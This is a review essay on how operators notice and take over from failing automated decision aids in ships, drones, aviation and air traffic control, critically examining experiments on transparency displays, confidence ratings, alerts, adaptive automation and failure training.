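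Participants attacked in 96% of the clearly justified cases, 2% of the clearly unjustified ones and 60% of the morally difficult ones. For these decisions, Salatino and colleagues reported differences only between the types of scenario. But an attack rate is a poor measure of reliance. If the AI recommends attacking in some cases and holding fire in others, people could follow it far more often without changing the total number of attacks. The morally difficult scenarios also had no agreed right answer, so nobody could count how often participants accepted wrong advice in them.

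Time pressure did affect how responsible participants felt, which they rated from −100 to 100 after each decision. The average rating was 73 when they had 15 seconds to decide and 71 when they had four. It was 75 without the AI and 69 with it. Salatino and colleagues interpret the lower rating under time pressure as support for the idea that time pressure leads to overreliance. The support is weak, because the comparison includes decisions that participants made without the AI. People may just feel less responsible for a decision made in four seconds. The difference is also small on a 200-point scale, and the ratings measure how participants felt, not how they used the advice.

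Military evidence is therefore still thin on whether time pressure makes people defer more to an AI aid. The West Point aircraft study does not provide that evidence either, because its test rounds gave cadets seven or ten seconds, never unlimited time. Salatino and colleagues' drone task could test this better with fairly small changes. Researchers would need to include some clearly wrong recommendations, compare each decision with the AI's advice, and check whether having only four seconds made officers follow both right and wrong advice more often.

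## What should the display tell the operator about the state of the system?

An operator with 20 seconds to take over can read only a line or two of text, so designers have to choose which facts about the aid to display. The five main kinds are its current mode, the health of its sensors and other inputs, its confidence, its reasoning, and its next intended action. Each should help with a different part of a takeover.

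### Five kinds of information on one display

Suppose the ferry's supervisor had this imaginary panel beside the camera feed when the workboat came into view. Its five lines could easily fit on a ship's display.

| Line on the panel | Kind of information | Step it should shorten |
|---|---|---|
| AUTO: aid steering, joystick overrides | Mode | Act |
| Radar OK, cameras OK, position accurate to 2 m | Health of sensors and inputs | Notice |
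| Confidence in traffic picture: 93% | Confidence | Notice |
| Tracking 2 vessels, both will pass behind the ferry | Reasoning | Diagnose |
| Next: hold course and speed for 60 seconds | Next intended action | Decide |

The mode line shows whether the supervisor or the autopilot is steering, and what will happen if the supervisor moves the joystick. A supervisor who misunderstands this may steer against the autopilot, or let go of the joystick thinking the autopilot has resumed steering.

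A sensor fault is often the first sign that an aid's decisions have become unreliable, so health information should help the supervisor notice trouble early. It has to be conspicuous, because a small indication can be missed. The officers of the cruise ship Royal Majesty overlooked one of this kind before the ship ran aground in 1995. Confidence ratings can also help, because someone supervising six ferries could look first at the one whose aid has the lowest rating.

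Showing the aid's reasoning should speed up diagnosis, because the supervisor can compare what the aid has taken into account with what the camera shows. Showing its next intended action helps with the decision, because the supervisor no longer has to guess whether the ferry is about to turn by itself. No display can shorten the last step, the wait for the ferry to respond.

In this example, the first three lines look normal. No sensor has failed, and the confidence rating cannot reflect a boat the aid has not detected. Only the last two lines hint at the mistake: the aid is tracking two vessels when the camera shows three, and it plans to hold a course that crosses the workboat's path.

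If the radar were broken, by contrast, the health line would be enough. Health and confidence information mostly reveal problems that the system can detect in itself, and the system could use the same measurements to prompt the operator to take over. An operator who has to take over without a prompt depends much more on seeing the system's reasoning and next action.

### The three-level transparency model

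Researchers who run experiments with unmanned vehicles usually classify what a display shows using a model that Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. The model has three cumulative levels. Level 1 shows the aid's goals and intentions, level 2 adds the reasoning behind its advice, and level 3 adds the predicted outcome of following that advice.

On the ferry, level 1 might show "crossing to the north quay". Level 2 would add "slowing down because a tanker is crossing from the right", and level 3 "will pass 60 metres behind the tanker". The levels resemble the three parts of situation awareness, applied to the aid instead of the traffic.

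Mode and sensor health have no obvious place in this model. Confidence overlaps with level 3, but *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* treats it separately because knowing how often the aid is right doesn't explain how it works. An experiment in which "transparency" helped people is therefore usually evidence about displaying the aid's reasoning and predictions, not its mode, sensor health or confidence.

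### Reasoning and confidence in a vehicle task

The same 2024 paper tested reasoning and confidence together. Its 131 students each completed 200 missions. They had up to 25 seconds per mission to choose between two unmanned vehicles, weighing travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could detect each vehicle. An aid recommended one vehicle and was right on 75% of missions.

For half of the missions, students had a basic display, roughly at level 1, which showed how much weight the aid gave to each of the three qualities. For the other half, they had a fuller display with all three levels, which added bar graphs of the aid's calculations, including the environmental factors, such as rain, that the aid had counted. If the aid overlooked a factor, that factor's symbol was missing from the graph, so a student could find the mistake by comparing the graph with the map. In some missions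 the aid made a mistake that did not change the best choice, so students could not simply reject the advice whenever they spotted an error.

| | Basic display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Self-rated workload (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft noted in *Correction* (2025) that one of the paper's tables had the two figures for correct advice swapped.

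The fuller display made students faster and slightly reduced their workload, but it did not help them catch more errors. In every 100 missions, the aid gave 25 wrong recommendations, and students followed about seven of them with either display. Overall accuracy rose from roughly 83% to 87%, almost entirely because students accepted more of the aid's correct recommendations. They also became more inclined to agree with the aid in general.

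The reasoning display did not help students notice the missed workboat, even though its graphs contained the evidence of every mistake and students had time to look for it. They may have used the graphs as a summary of the two vehicles instead of checking them against the map, which would explain why they decided faster.

As a rough baseline, students in the practice missions, which they did without the aid, chose correctly 83% of the time and took about 14 seconds. With the basic display, the aid therefore saved time but did not make students more accurate. The fuller display added a few points of accuracy, although some of that gain could have come from practice.

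About half of the students also saw a confidence rating with each recommendation. They learned beforehand that "highly confident" meant 90% and "somewhat confident" meant 60%, and both labels matched the aid's record. The ratings made no overall difference. Students with ratings accepted 89% of correct advice and rejected 72% of wrong advice, while students without them accepted 88% and rejected 73%.

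The students did pay attention to the ratings. When the aid was "somewhat confident", they took 12.0 seconds to make a correct decision and rejected 74% of wrong advice. When it was "highly confident", they took 10.3 seconds and rejected 64%. In 100 missions, they would have followed about seven pieces of wrong advice: five of the 20 rated "somewhat confident" and two of the five rated "highly confident". The total would have been the same without ratings, although the ratings changed which errors the students caught.

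The researchers expected a low rating to prompt students to study the aid's reasoning more closely, so that the two kinds of information would work better together, but they found no sign of this.

An older experiment with pilots had a better result. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave pilots a continuously updated confidence display for decisions about ice on the aircraft, and these pilots showed less automation bias than pilots who knew only the aid's overall reliability. But the aid's low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could do well by always rejecting it, and some did. Advice that is right 60% of the time is much harder to use, because rejecting all of it would do more harm than good.

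### A collision-avoidance aid

Confidence ratings did no better in a simulated ship task. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), psychology students steered a ship through 40 encounters with another vessel. Sixteen seconds into each encounter, an aid recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course. The students then had eight seconds to pause the simulation and choose what to do.

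In the second of two experiments, 28 of the 56 students saw the aid's confidence as a percentage. The aid was right on 75% of its turn recommendations.

| | With confidence ratings | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Turn advice followed | 75.3% | 72.2% |
| Right turn advice followed | 76.2% | 74.5% |
| Wrong turn advice followed | 60.6% | 51.3% |
| Trust in the aid (10-point scale) | 7.2 | 8.1 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and the ships passed each other at about the same distance in both groups. The largest difference was in the wrong direction, because students with ratings followed more of the wrong advice. With only eight wrong recommendations per student, this could easily be chance.

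The ratings may have been too similar to be useful. They ran from 65–69% for the hardest encounters to 75–80% for the easiest. The aid was right in 59% of the hardest encounters and all of the easiest, so the ratings showed a difference of about 10 points when the real difference was about 40. Students also saw a score after every encounter, and as a group they followed the advice less often in hard encounters (64%) than in easy ones (81%). They may have worked out for themselves much of what the ratings could have shown them.

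Pharmer and colleagues' first experiment tested an explanation given before the task, so that students didn't have to spend time reading it during the task. The rules of the road generally favour turning right to pass behind another ship. In an earlier version of the task, students had often refused advice to turn left, even when left was safer. The researchers therefore built the rules into the aid's calculations and told 72 students that they had done so.

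Students followed correct advice to turn left 61% of the time, compared with 48% in the earlier experiment, and followed wrong advice 68% of the time, compared with 85%. A designer would want people to accept more good advice and less bad advice in this way, but no display in the vehicle task achieved it.

The comparison is weak because the two groups of students took part in separate experiments, and the algorithm changed at the same time as the instructions. Pharmer and colleagues also give two figures for the earlier rate of following left-turn advice, 48% in their results and 63% in their introduction. If 63% is the right baseline, the explanation did not increase acceptance. They report improved safety in one place and no difference in another.

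Like the vehicle task, both ship experiments measured whether people accepted advice. Students controlled the ship throughout, so nobody had to take over from the aid.

### Army aviators and a panel they may not have needed

An experiment with military pilots appears to show that information about the system's state can do harm. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), mainly from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, tested 24 qualified US Army aviators with an average of about 2,590 flight hours.

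Each aviator did four tasks at once on a desktop simulator. They pressed a button when a light came on, retuned a radio when a message used their call sign, kept a drifting circle on a target with a joystick, and pumped fuel between tanks to keep two levels steady. The automation could do any of these tasks. Vogl and colleagues set it to score about 80% (85% on the joystick task), which is slightly better than a novice.

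The system estimated the aviator's workload from the combination of tasks under way. If the estimate rose above an upper limit, the system picked the task whose removal would help most and moved to automate it. If the estimate fell below a lower limit, it moved to give a task back.

Vogl and colleagues varied what the display showed in this arrangement and how transfers happened. In half of the sessions, a panel showed the estimated workload and the limits that triggered a transfer. In the other half, aviators saw only a row of switches. When transfers required consent, a switch changed colour to suggest a transfer and the aviator decided whether to make it. When transfers were forced, the system took tasks and gave them back, and the aviator could neither start nor refuse a transfer. Every aviator spent ten minutes in each of the four combinations.

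Vogl and colleagues concluded that the panel raised workload and reduced situation awareness, while consent preserved awareness and improved trust. They recommend hiding the panel's information by default, making it available in training or on request, and using forced transfers only in emergencies.

The averages they publish support some of these conclusions much better than others. Higher numbers are better in every row except the first.

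| | Panel hidden, forced | Panel hidden, consent | Panel shown, forced | Panel shown, consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated workload (0 to 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Score for responding to lights | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Score on the radio task | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Perception (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
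| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

The conclusion that the panel increased workload is the hardest to accept. Aviators rated their workload about the same with the panel (61.0 on average) as without it (61.4). The increase appears only in an index that combines ten measures, and it comes mainly from two of them, multitasking efficiency and responses to the lights. On average, aviators did better on both with the panel, which should have counted as lower workload.

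Either the table or the analysis must have a sign reversed. Vogl and colleagues built the index with principal components analysis, which condenses many measures into a few whose signs are arbitrary, so a reversal would be easy to miss. Until somebody checks the data, the experiment is not good evidence that showing system state increases workload.

The researchers measured awareness by freezing the simulation and asking questions. They found that comprehension was lower with the panel, mostly when transfers were forced. It fell from 0.70 to 0.57 with forced transfers and from 0.85 to 0.82 with consent. An aviator who has to follow both the panel and unexpected changes in who is doing what may have too much to keep track of.

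The text and the table disagree again on projection, the ability to foresee what comes next. Vogl and colleagues write that aviators did better without the panel, but the averages are 0.29 without it and 0.63 with it. Either way, their example of a projection question is how many seconds remained until the next request for a workload rating, which a pilot has little need to foresee.

The result for consent is more convincing. Comprehension averaged 0.84 with consent and 0.64 with forced transfers. One question was which tasks the automation had been doing, and operators who set the switches themselves are bound to remember that better. But remembering it is also useful in practice, because an operator who has approved every change of mode is more likely to know the current mode when something goes wrong.

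Consent also lowered aviators' scores on perception, which covers questions such as which lights were on (0.56 with consent, 0.64 without). Perhaps they were attending to the switches. But they did much better on the radio task, averaging 69 with consent compared with 44 under forced transfers.

The conclusion about trust is based on where aviators looked, since their questionnaire answers did not differ. While the automation managed the fuel, they spent about 26% of their looking time on the fuel display with forced transfers and 13% with consent. Vogl and colleagues interpret less looking as better-calibrated trust. That is debatable when the automation performs at only about 80%, because an operator who stops checking is more likely to make an omission error.

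Vogl and colleagues measured the aviators' condition while the automation worked at its usual standard. They did not stage a sudden failure or report how quickly aviators resumed a task that the system had handed back. The experiment therefore does not show how well aviators would take over from a failing aid, whether they would regain control in time, or whether they would accept a specific piece of bad advice.

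### Why did showing more help in one experiment and not in another?

The vehicle task and the aviator experiment conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both measured self-rated workload, which fell slightly with the fuller vehicle display and did not change with the aviators' panel. The aviators' loss of comprehension still needs an explanation, as does the failure of confidence ratings in two experiments.

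Other research mostly favours transparency. Pharmer and colleagues summarise a meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) in which transparency led to a large improvement in accuracy and a medium improvement in speed. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* also reports that situation awareness improved in several studies, while a few had mixed results.

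Reading time does not explain these results, though it must matter at some point. Students in the vehicle task decided about a second faster with the fuller display, and the display still improved accuracy when Tatasciore and Loft cut the time from 25 seconds to 12. A confidence rating did not help, even though it takes almost no time to read.

The number of tasks is a more likely explanation. The students made one decision at a time, while the aviators had to divide their attention among four tasks. However, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites a 2023 experiment that added another task to the vehicle task, and the fuller display still improved accuracy without increasing workload. That experiment added only one task, so its participants still had far fewer tasks than the aviators.

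Some information may even be more valuable to people who have more to do. In earlier research, alarms that distinguished likely from very likely problems helped people more than on-off alarms did. Those participants had another task, so they had less time to check each alarm. A confidence rating could similarly be more useful to someone supervising six ferries than it was to students with only one decision to make.

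The type of information each display gave probably best explains why their results differed. The bar graphs in the vehicle task did arithmetic that students would otherwise have had to do themselves. The aviators' panel showed why the automation might take or return a task, but it did not help them tune the radio or balance the fuel, or show whether the automation was doing its own tasks properly. It also let them adjust how the system made its decisions, which gave them one more thing to manage.

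Confidence ratings show how likely an error is but not where to find it, so an operator who sees a low rating still has to do the whole check. This explanation fits the results, but none of these experiments tested it directly by changing only the type of information.

Finally, the aviators might have benefited from the panel if they could have opened it when they wanted. Vogl and colleagues recommend this but did not test it. A display on request could work well for diagnosis, when an operator already suspects a problem. It would not help the operator notice one. Tatasciore and colleagues found that people mostly ask when a decision looks difficult, and a supervisor who believes the harbour is clear has no reason to ask.

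*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* proposes addressing this with a system that estimates the operator's mental load and decides what to explain and when. But mental load is hard to estimate. Vogl and colleagues calculated it from the tasks in their simulation because they consider it technically infeasible, for now, to turn noisy body signals such as heart rate into reliable decisions. If a wrong estimate led the display to hide the aid's reasoning, it could slow a takeover.

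### Between the alert and the override

The evidence so far comes from computer tasks. In 2025, Christensen and colleagues studied what people wanted from the display during takeovers of a real vessel, a five-metre self-steering research boat in a Norwegian harbour. The five participants came from within the organisation. Two had experience of driving boats, but none had driven one remotely.

Participants imagined being a captain on shore in charge of ten ferries. They did not know in advance about the hazard, a diver's flag on a buoy. The researchers raised the alert by hand. A vision-language model, an AI model that interprets images and text, then chose one of several short paths drawn on the camera image and wrote an explanation. This took about 30 seconds. The boat moved off slowly along the chosen path. The participant came to the control station, took over with the joystick and steered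 to the nearest dock.

All five participants took over safely. They thought aloud during the run and answered questions afterwards. The researchers did not measure takeover times or compare different displays. The study is useful for finding out what confused people, but it cannot show how much a better display would help.

The most serious confusion was about mode. Several participants were unsure whether the automation was steering or only making a suggestion. The boat's controls had an intermediate state that could make this harder to follow. The command sent to the thrusters was

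*command = (1 − α) × automation + (0.5 + 0.5α) × operator*

where α rises from 0 to 1 after the operator moves the joystick. At first the automation's command counts in full and the operator's counts for half. Halfway through, the weights are 0.5 and 0.75, and at the end only the operator's command counts. A gradual change avoids a sudden jolt, but for a moment both are steering. Christensen and colleagues recommend a permanent mode indicator with three states, automatic, manual and hybrid, and a clear message at every change.

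Participants also found the written explanation too long. In one run it was about 50 words, including the proposed action. At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, that takes roughly 12 seconds, more than half of a 20-second time budget. "Diver flag to starboard, steering left" gives the essentials and takes less than two seconds to read. Participants wanted an explanation of about that length, with details on request, but the study did not test a shorter version.

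Participants were uncertain when the system had first detected the hazard, even though the map showed the time since detection. Adding another line of text to the map would not have solved this, because the map and the camera image were on separate screens. People who concentrated on the camera tended to miss the map's markers and the boat's predicted path, while those who relied on the map paid less attention to what was happening in the water.

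Participants asked for information drawn directly on the camera image. They wanted a label on the hazard with its distance and direction, the boat's planned path, a recommended safe corridor, and tracking that kept the hazard continuously marked. For the harbour ferry, a display like this could outline each vessel the aid is tracking and draw the ferry's planned course across the water. The workboat would be the only boat without an outline, and the planned course would run straight across its path. The supervisor would get the same evidence as from the last two lines of the imaginary panel, without having to look away from the boats or count them.

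## Which changes to design, training and staffing improve takeover?

A clearer display helps the ferry's supervisor only while they are looking at it. Designers and managers can also change how much the aid does, when it prompts supervisors to step in, how supervisors train and how many ferries each one watches. Researchers have rarely tested these changes by making an aid fail and timing the operator's response. More often they have measured trust, workload or agreement with advice, all of which can improve without operators taking over any sooner.

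### An aid that does less

An operator who still chooses each action has to keep track of the situation, and so has less to catch up on when the aid fails. The main evidence for this is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later defended it against critics in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*.

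Few of the experiments reported effect sizes. The researchers therefore ranked the versions of the automation in each experiment from least to most automated, ranked them again by their results, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if they are opposite and 0 if they are unrelated.

| What changes as automation increases | Average tau | Experiments |
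|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 | 16 |
| Manual performance after it breaks down | −0.34 | 9 |
| Self-rated workload | −0.24 | 12 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 11 |

More automation improved performance while it worked but worsened it after a breakdown. This trade-off looked much steeper when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In experiments that included both kinds of automation, the average correlation (tau) between the degree of automation and manual performance after a breakdown was −0.90.

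That figure is fragile because, according to the table of individual results, only two of the six experiments that crossed the line measured manual performance after a breakdown. Both came from a Berlin group that included two of the researchers behind the meta-analysis, and one was reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*.

The tau of −0.34 is better supported, but its p-value of 0.03 comes from a one-tailed test for harm, and a two-tailed test would give about 0.06. Tau has no units, so designers cannot use it to estimate how many seconds a lower degree of automation would save. Students took part in all but four of the experiments, and the automation broke down completely, so the operator had to do the whole task by hand. The ferry's aid, by contrast, keeps steering after it has failed to detect the workboat.

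Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the trade-off with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. Crews ran test procedures with the help of software at several degrees of automation. With more automation, crews dealt with failures no worse and scored higher on the researchers' measure of awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the trade-off is of little use to designers of complex systems.

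Wickens and colleagues reply that the crews faced the wrong kind of failure, since a valve did not close while the procedure software apparently kept working. They also object that the awareness questions covered which readings were important but not their current values. The operators' own ratings of how far they were out of the loop did follow the predicted pattern. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the meta-analysis's ranking method can support its conclusions.

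The objection about the valve matters most here, because people have no reason to take over from an aid that is working. But even if the objection is correct, it does not supply the missing evidence. Wickens and colleagues accept that the meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings.

Two other experiments are consistent with the meta-analysis. In the experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, students resolved missed conflicts 12.1 seconds sooner with the lower degree of automation. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system perormance* (2014), a computer located and identified targets for pilots. The pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when they kept the final decision to release a weapon than under full automation. The monitoring task measured alertness during normal operation, so the result supports leaving weapon release to the pilot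 but does not show how well pilots recover from a wrong identification.

An aid that does less also helps less when nothing goes wrong. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, people correctly identified fewer targets by hand than with automation that acted once they approved or unless they vetoed it. Balfe et al. found in *Impact of Automation* that workload fell as automation increased, even during disruptions, although a middle level of automation gave much of the benefit.

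Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the aid fails. Suppose that it misses a share *m* of conflicts. With less automation, operators catch an extra share *g* of those misses, but they mishandle a share *e* of the conflicts that the aid used to resolve. Less automation then prevents more failures than it causes if

*m × g > (1 − m) × e*

If having the aid do less lets operators correctly handle ten percentage points more of the conflicts it misses, the benefit depends on how often the aid fails. When it misses 20% of conflicts, as in the students' experiment, operators can mishandle up to 2.5% of the rest before the gain is cancelled. When it misses only 1%, that limit falls to about 0.1%. Having the aid do less is therefore a good remedy when the aid is mediocre, but not when it hardly ever fails, unless those rare failures are far worse than the operator's ordinary mistakes.

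Transparency may be a cheaper alternative. According to National Academies slides on human-machine teaming, it reduced the harm from automation failures in 12 of 15 studies. In the vehicle task, however, students followed about as much wrong advice with the fuller display as without it.

### Earlier and graded alerts

An alert saves the operator from having to find the problem. The ferry experiment tested the effect of alerts on takeover itself. When operators had three ferries to supervise and 20 seconds to respond, only those who received a takeover request took over in time.

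That result shows that an alert helps, but not when it should sound. An earlier alert gives the operator more time but also sounds for more encounters that would have ended safely. If ten of 1,000 encounters between ferries and other boats needed a takeover, an alert 20 seconds before a collision might catch nine of the ten and also sound for 20 harmless encounters. At 60 seconds, it might catch all ten and sound for 100 harmless ones. The share of alerts that are genuine would fall from 31% to 9%.

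People stop responding to alerts that are usually false. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* (Hinss, Brock and Roy, 2022) reports that repeated exposure has made people less sensitive to safety alerts in health care, mining and construction. People can also start to ignore genuine alerts if they keep clearing by themselves. On the morning of 23 March 2019, the generators of the cruise ship Viking Sky set off 18 low-oil alarms in four hours, and each cleared within seconds (Porathe, 2023, *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*). The ship sailed on into a storm and lost all power that afternoon.

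Graded alerts are a compromise. The ferry could show a quiet notice at 60 seconds and sound an alarm at 20 seconds only if the danger remained. A supervisor could start diagnosing the problem at the notice, or wait if busy with another ferry.

Porathe has sketched a screen along these lines for remote ship operators. An orange border means the ship has a warning but needs no manual action. An icon shows the type of encounter, and a shrinking red circle counts down to when the ship will manoeuvre by itself. The operator can click on a different action before then. A countdown like that could have helped the captains in Wróbel and colleagues' study, who seemed to discover how urgent a call was only when they reached the bridge.

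No one has yet reported takeover times with Porathe's screen. Its usefulness depends on the aid having understood the situation, as Porathe acknowledges, so it would show nothing about a workboat that the aid had missed.

Even after a good alert, the operator has to diagnose the problem. For *Avoiding automation surprise*, Grindley, Phillips and colleagues interviewed nine pilots of medium and large drones, five of them serving in the Royal Air Force. Each pilot described one intervention they had started and one the system had started. When the system had started the intervention, pilots often talked about trying to work out the cause of the problem while choosing what to do. An alert that names the cause could shorten this step, but operators may find it harder to doubt when it is wrong, because they have done less of the reasoning themselves.

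### Actions that buy time

A system that detects a problem can slow down, stop or hold its position to give the operator more time to catch up and take over.

If a ferry travelling at 6 knots detects an obstacle 60 metres ahead, its supervisor has about 19 seconds to take over. Dropping to 3 knots immediately would extend that to about 39 seconds. In the invented control room with a median takeover time of 25 seconds, this would cut the share of late takeovers from about 66% to 23%. The gain would be somewhat smaller on a real ferry, which needs time to slow down.

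The ferry experiment gives indirect support for slowing the vessel, since only operators with the shorter time window were late, but the researchers did not compare a ferry that slowed down with one that kept going. All five participants on Christensen and colleagues' research boat took over safely while it moved slowly, but nobody tried the same takeover at normal speed.

An action that is safe in one situation may be dangerous in the next. In the ferry experiment, stopping for the first boat put the ferry in front of the second.

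The Viking Sky incident shows the same problem on a larger scale. Porathe infers from an interim investigation report and press coverage that the generators shut themselves down to avoid damage from low oil pressure. The shutdown protected the machinery but left a ship with 1,373 people aboard drifting towards reefs in a storm, about half an hour from sheltered water. The crew restarted the generators when the ship was roughly its own length from grounding. Porathe would have let the crew postpone the shutdown and risk damaging the engines.

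A holding action should therefore take account of the surroundings, and the operator should be able to cancel it. It also has to work without an operator, because the data link may fail or nobody may answer. Porathe argues that automation should never hand control of a ship to someone who is unprepared. For a weapon, the obvious holding action is to hold fire, which gives the operator time to check a target ashore but does not stop an incoming missile.

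### A judgement before the advice

Operators who must answer before they see the aid's answer have something to compare with its advice. The best test of this is still Swaroop and colleagues' study using medicine puzzles, in which people under time pressure agreed with 44% of the bad advice when they had to answer first, compared with 59% when they did not.

The puzzles did not test takeover, and participants had about a minute for each. An operator with 20 seconds doesn't have time to give a first answer. Cao and colleagues' results suggest that giving one may also make hurried people stick to it when the aid is right.

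Having people answer before they receive advice does not eliminate automation bias. Every West Point cadet did this, and they still followed 8.3% of the wrong recommendations. Armed forces that show the recommendation straight away should probably expect a higher rate, because the cadets' rate already includes whatever protection answering first offers.

Asking for a separate judgement first is harder with an aid that steers continuously, because nobody can make one before every small change of course. A control room could ask for one occasionally. For example, the supervisor might mark every vessel visible on the camera before the display showed which ones the aid was tracking. A workboat the aid had missed would then be easier to notice. This would adapt a method for checking advice to finding omissions, but it is untested.

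### Automation that adapts to the operator

Adaptive automation adjusts how much the aid does during a shift according to the operator's condition. Sensors record signals such as the operator's brain activity, heart rate or gaze, and software uses them to estimate a mental state such as vigilance. If the estimate crosses a limit, the system gives the operator more or less work, then measures again to check the effect. In principle, operators benefit from a high degree of automation for most of the shift and return to hands-on work before they drift too far out of the loop.

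In *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* (2019), Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues tested adaptive automation with 14 professional Italian air traffic controllers. They supervised simulated traffic around Munich airport in two 45-minute sessions, each with about 100 aircraft. In one session, the automation stayed at a high level and resolved conflicts by itself. In the other, it could switch to a low level every five minutes, depending on the controller's brain signals.

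At the low level, controllers had to accept each aircraft and resolve conflicts themselves. They also answered questions about the traffic. The display highlighted any aircraft they had not looked at while it flew 1.5 nautical miles, which takes about 22 seconds at 250 knots.

To calibrate the system, each controller watched traffic for 15 minutes with electrodes on the scalp. The software learned to distinguish the first five minutes, when the researchers assumed vigilance was high, from the last five, when they assumed it was low. It then scored vigilance on a scale meant to run from 0 (low) to 1 (high).

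| | High automation throughout | Adaptive automation |
|---|---|---|
| Average vigilance score | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Time classified as low vigilance | 60% | 39% |
| Fall in vigilance between the first and last five minutes | 49.9% | 21.4% |
| Self-rated workload | 38 | 43 |

The differences in the first two rows were statistically significant. The researchers did not test the third, and the difference in workload could be chance. Controllers also looked at newly arrived aircraft slightly sooner with adaptive automation (p = 0.045), which is some evidence that their behaviour changed along with their brain signals.

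The calibration makes the vigilance scores hard to interpret. In the first five minutes of calibration, the researchers asked each controller two questions about the traffic to raise vigilance, and none later. The software may therefore have learned to recognise someone answering or expecting questions. Controllers also received questions at the low level of automation, which could have raised their scores without making them better at noticing a failure.

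The trial did not measure takeover. Di Flumeri and colleagues say they could not measure performance because the controllers had no manual actions to perform while the automation was in full control. They also did not include a session in which the automation changed level at random, which they expect would have slowed the decline in vigilance, but less effectively. Until someone makes that comparison, it remains possible that a simple timer that periodically gives controllers some work would do as well as the electrodes.

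Vogl (2026), who works at the US Army laboratory that ran the aviator experiment, argues in *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation* that an operator's measured state does not by itself justify an intervention. Vogl divides the process from sensor to action into six layers: collecting measurements, checking their quality, comparing them with the person's normal readings and current task, inferring a state, forecasting a risk, and deciding whether to act.

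Each layer can fail even if the earlier ones succeed. The same physical signs may come from workload, stress, fatigue or surprise. A person correctly judged to be tired may still perform well by making an extra effort. A forecast that an operator will respond late if nothing changes is little help in predicting what will happen if the system changes the task. Vogl cites an experiment in which heart-rate triggers moved work between person and machine more often than performance triggers did, with benefits that varied by task.

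Vogl therefore wants designers to treat doing nothing as a legitimate choice. The system could also predict late responses directly instead of labelling a psychological state, provided researchers had validated those predictions separately. The proposal is conceptual and untested, but it is relevant to a gap in the controllers' trial, where a vigilance score rose but it remains unknown whether controllers would have caught more conflicts.

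It is unclear whether the system should give a less alert operator more work or less. Di Flumeri and colleagues gave less vigilant controllers more to do. In a study by Griffiths and colleagues, however, students missed more conflicts when their workload or fatigue rose, which suggests giving a tired operator less to do. Both approaches could be right, since boredom and overwork can each tire a person, but a system that mistakes one for the other will make the problem worse.

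Transferring work also has drawbacks. Army aviators understood the situation better when they approved each transfer than when the system transferred work without their approval. But if the operator is too drowsy to respond, requiring approval weakens the case for having the system adapt at all.

Military trials are at an early stage. In *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026), participants flew simulated strike missions without help, with an autopilot they could switch on, or with an AI that suggested when it should take over altitude and heading. They missed 33.3% of strikes without help, 12.5% with the autopilot and 8.3% with the AI. They also rated themselves more alert with the AI.

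The published averages are consistent with only eight flights per condition and 24 strikes, in which case participants would have missed eight strikes without help, three with the autopilot and two with the AI. The one-strike difference between the autopilot and the AI is too small to mean much. Participants also always flew first without help, then with the autopilot, then with the AI, and repeated that sequence once, so practice could explain part of the improvement. In any case, control passed from the person to the machine, which is easier than the reverse.

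*Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* describes a more promising kind of test, an air traffic simulation with eight minutes of high automation, eight of low automation, and then eight of high automation with malfunctions. To find out whether a period of manual work helps people catch malfunctions, researchers would need to compare this sequence with one in which automation stayed high throughout.

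### Practice with failures

Training can let operators experience an aid's failure instead of only hearing that one is possible. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared the two approaches with 24 people who ran a process-control simulation with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants encountered faults for which the aid gave no alarm, while the others were only told that it might fail.

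Participants who had experienced missed alarms later made fewer omission errors and were less complacent about the alarms, but they were no better at rejecting wrong diagnoses. They seem to have learned to look for faults themselves while continuing to trust the aid's diagnoses.

Fewer omission errors are the relevant result for unprompted takeover, because the operator has to act without an alarm. However, the experiment was small, with 24 participants, and did not show that people regain control within a time budget. It was also done in process control, and similar trials with naval crews, ship operators or controllers are hard to find.

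*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review, however, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias and that simple practice does not overcome complacency, even among experts. These findings are compatible with the more positive ones if training reduces one kind of error without removing the others. None of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis used this kind of failure training, so the trade-off found there may be milder for people who have had the training.

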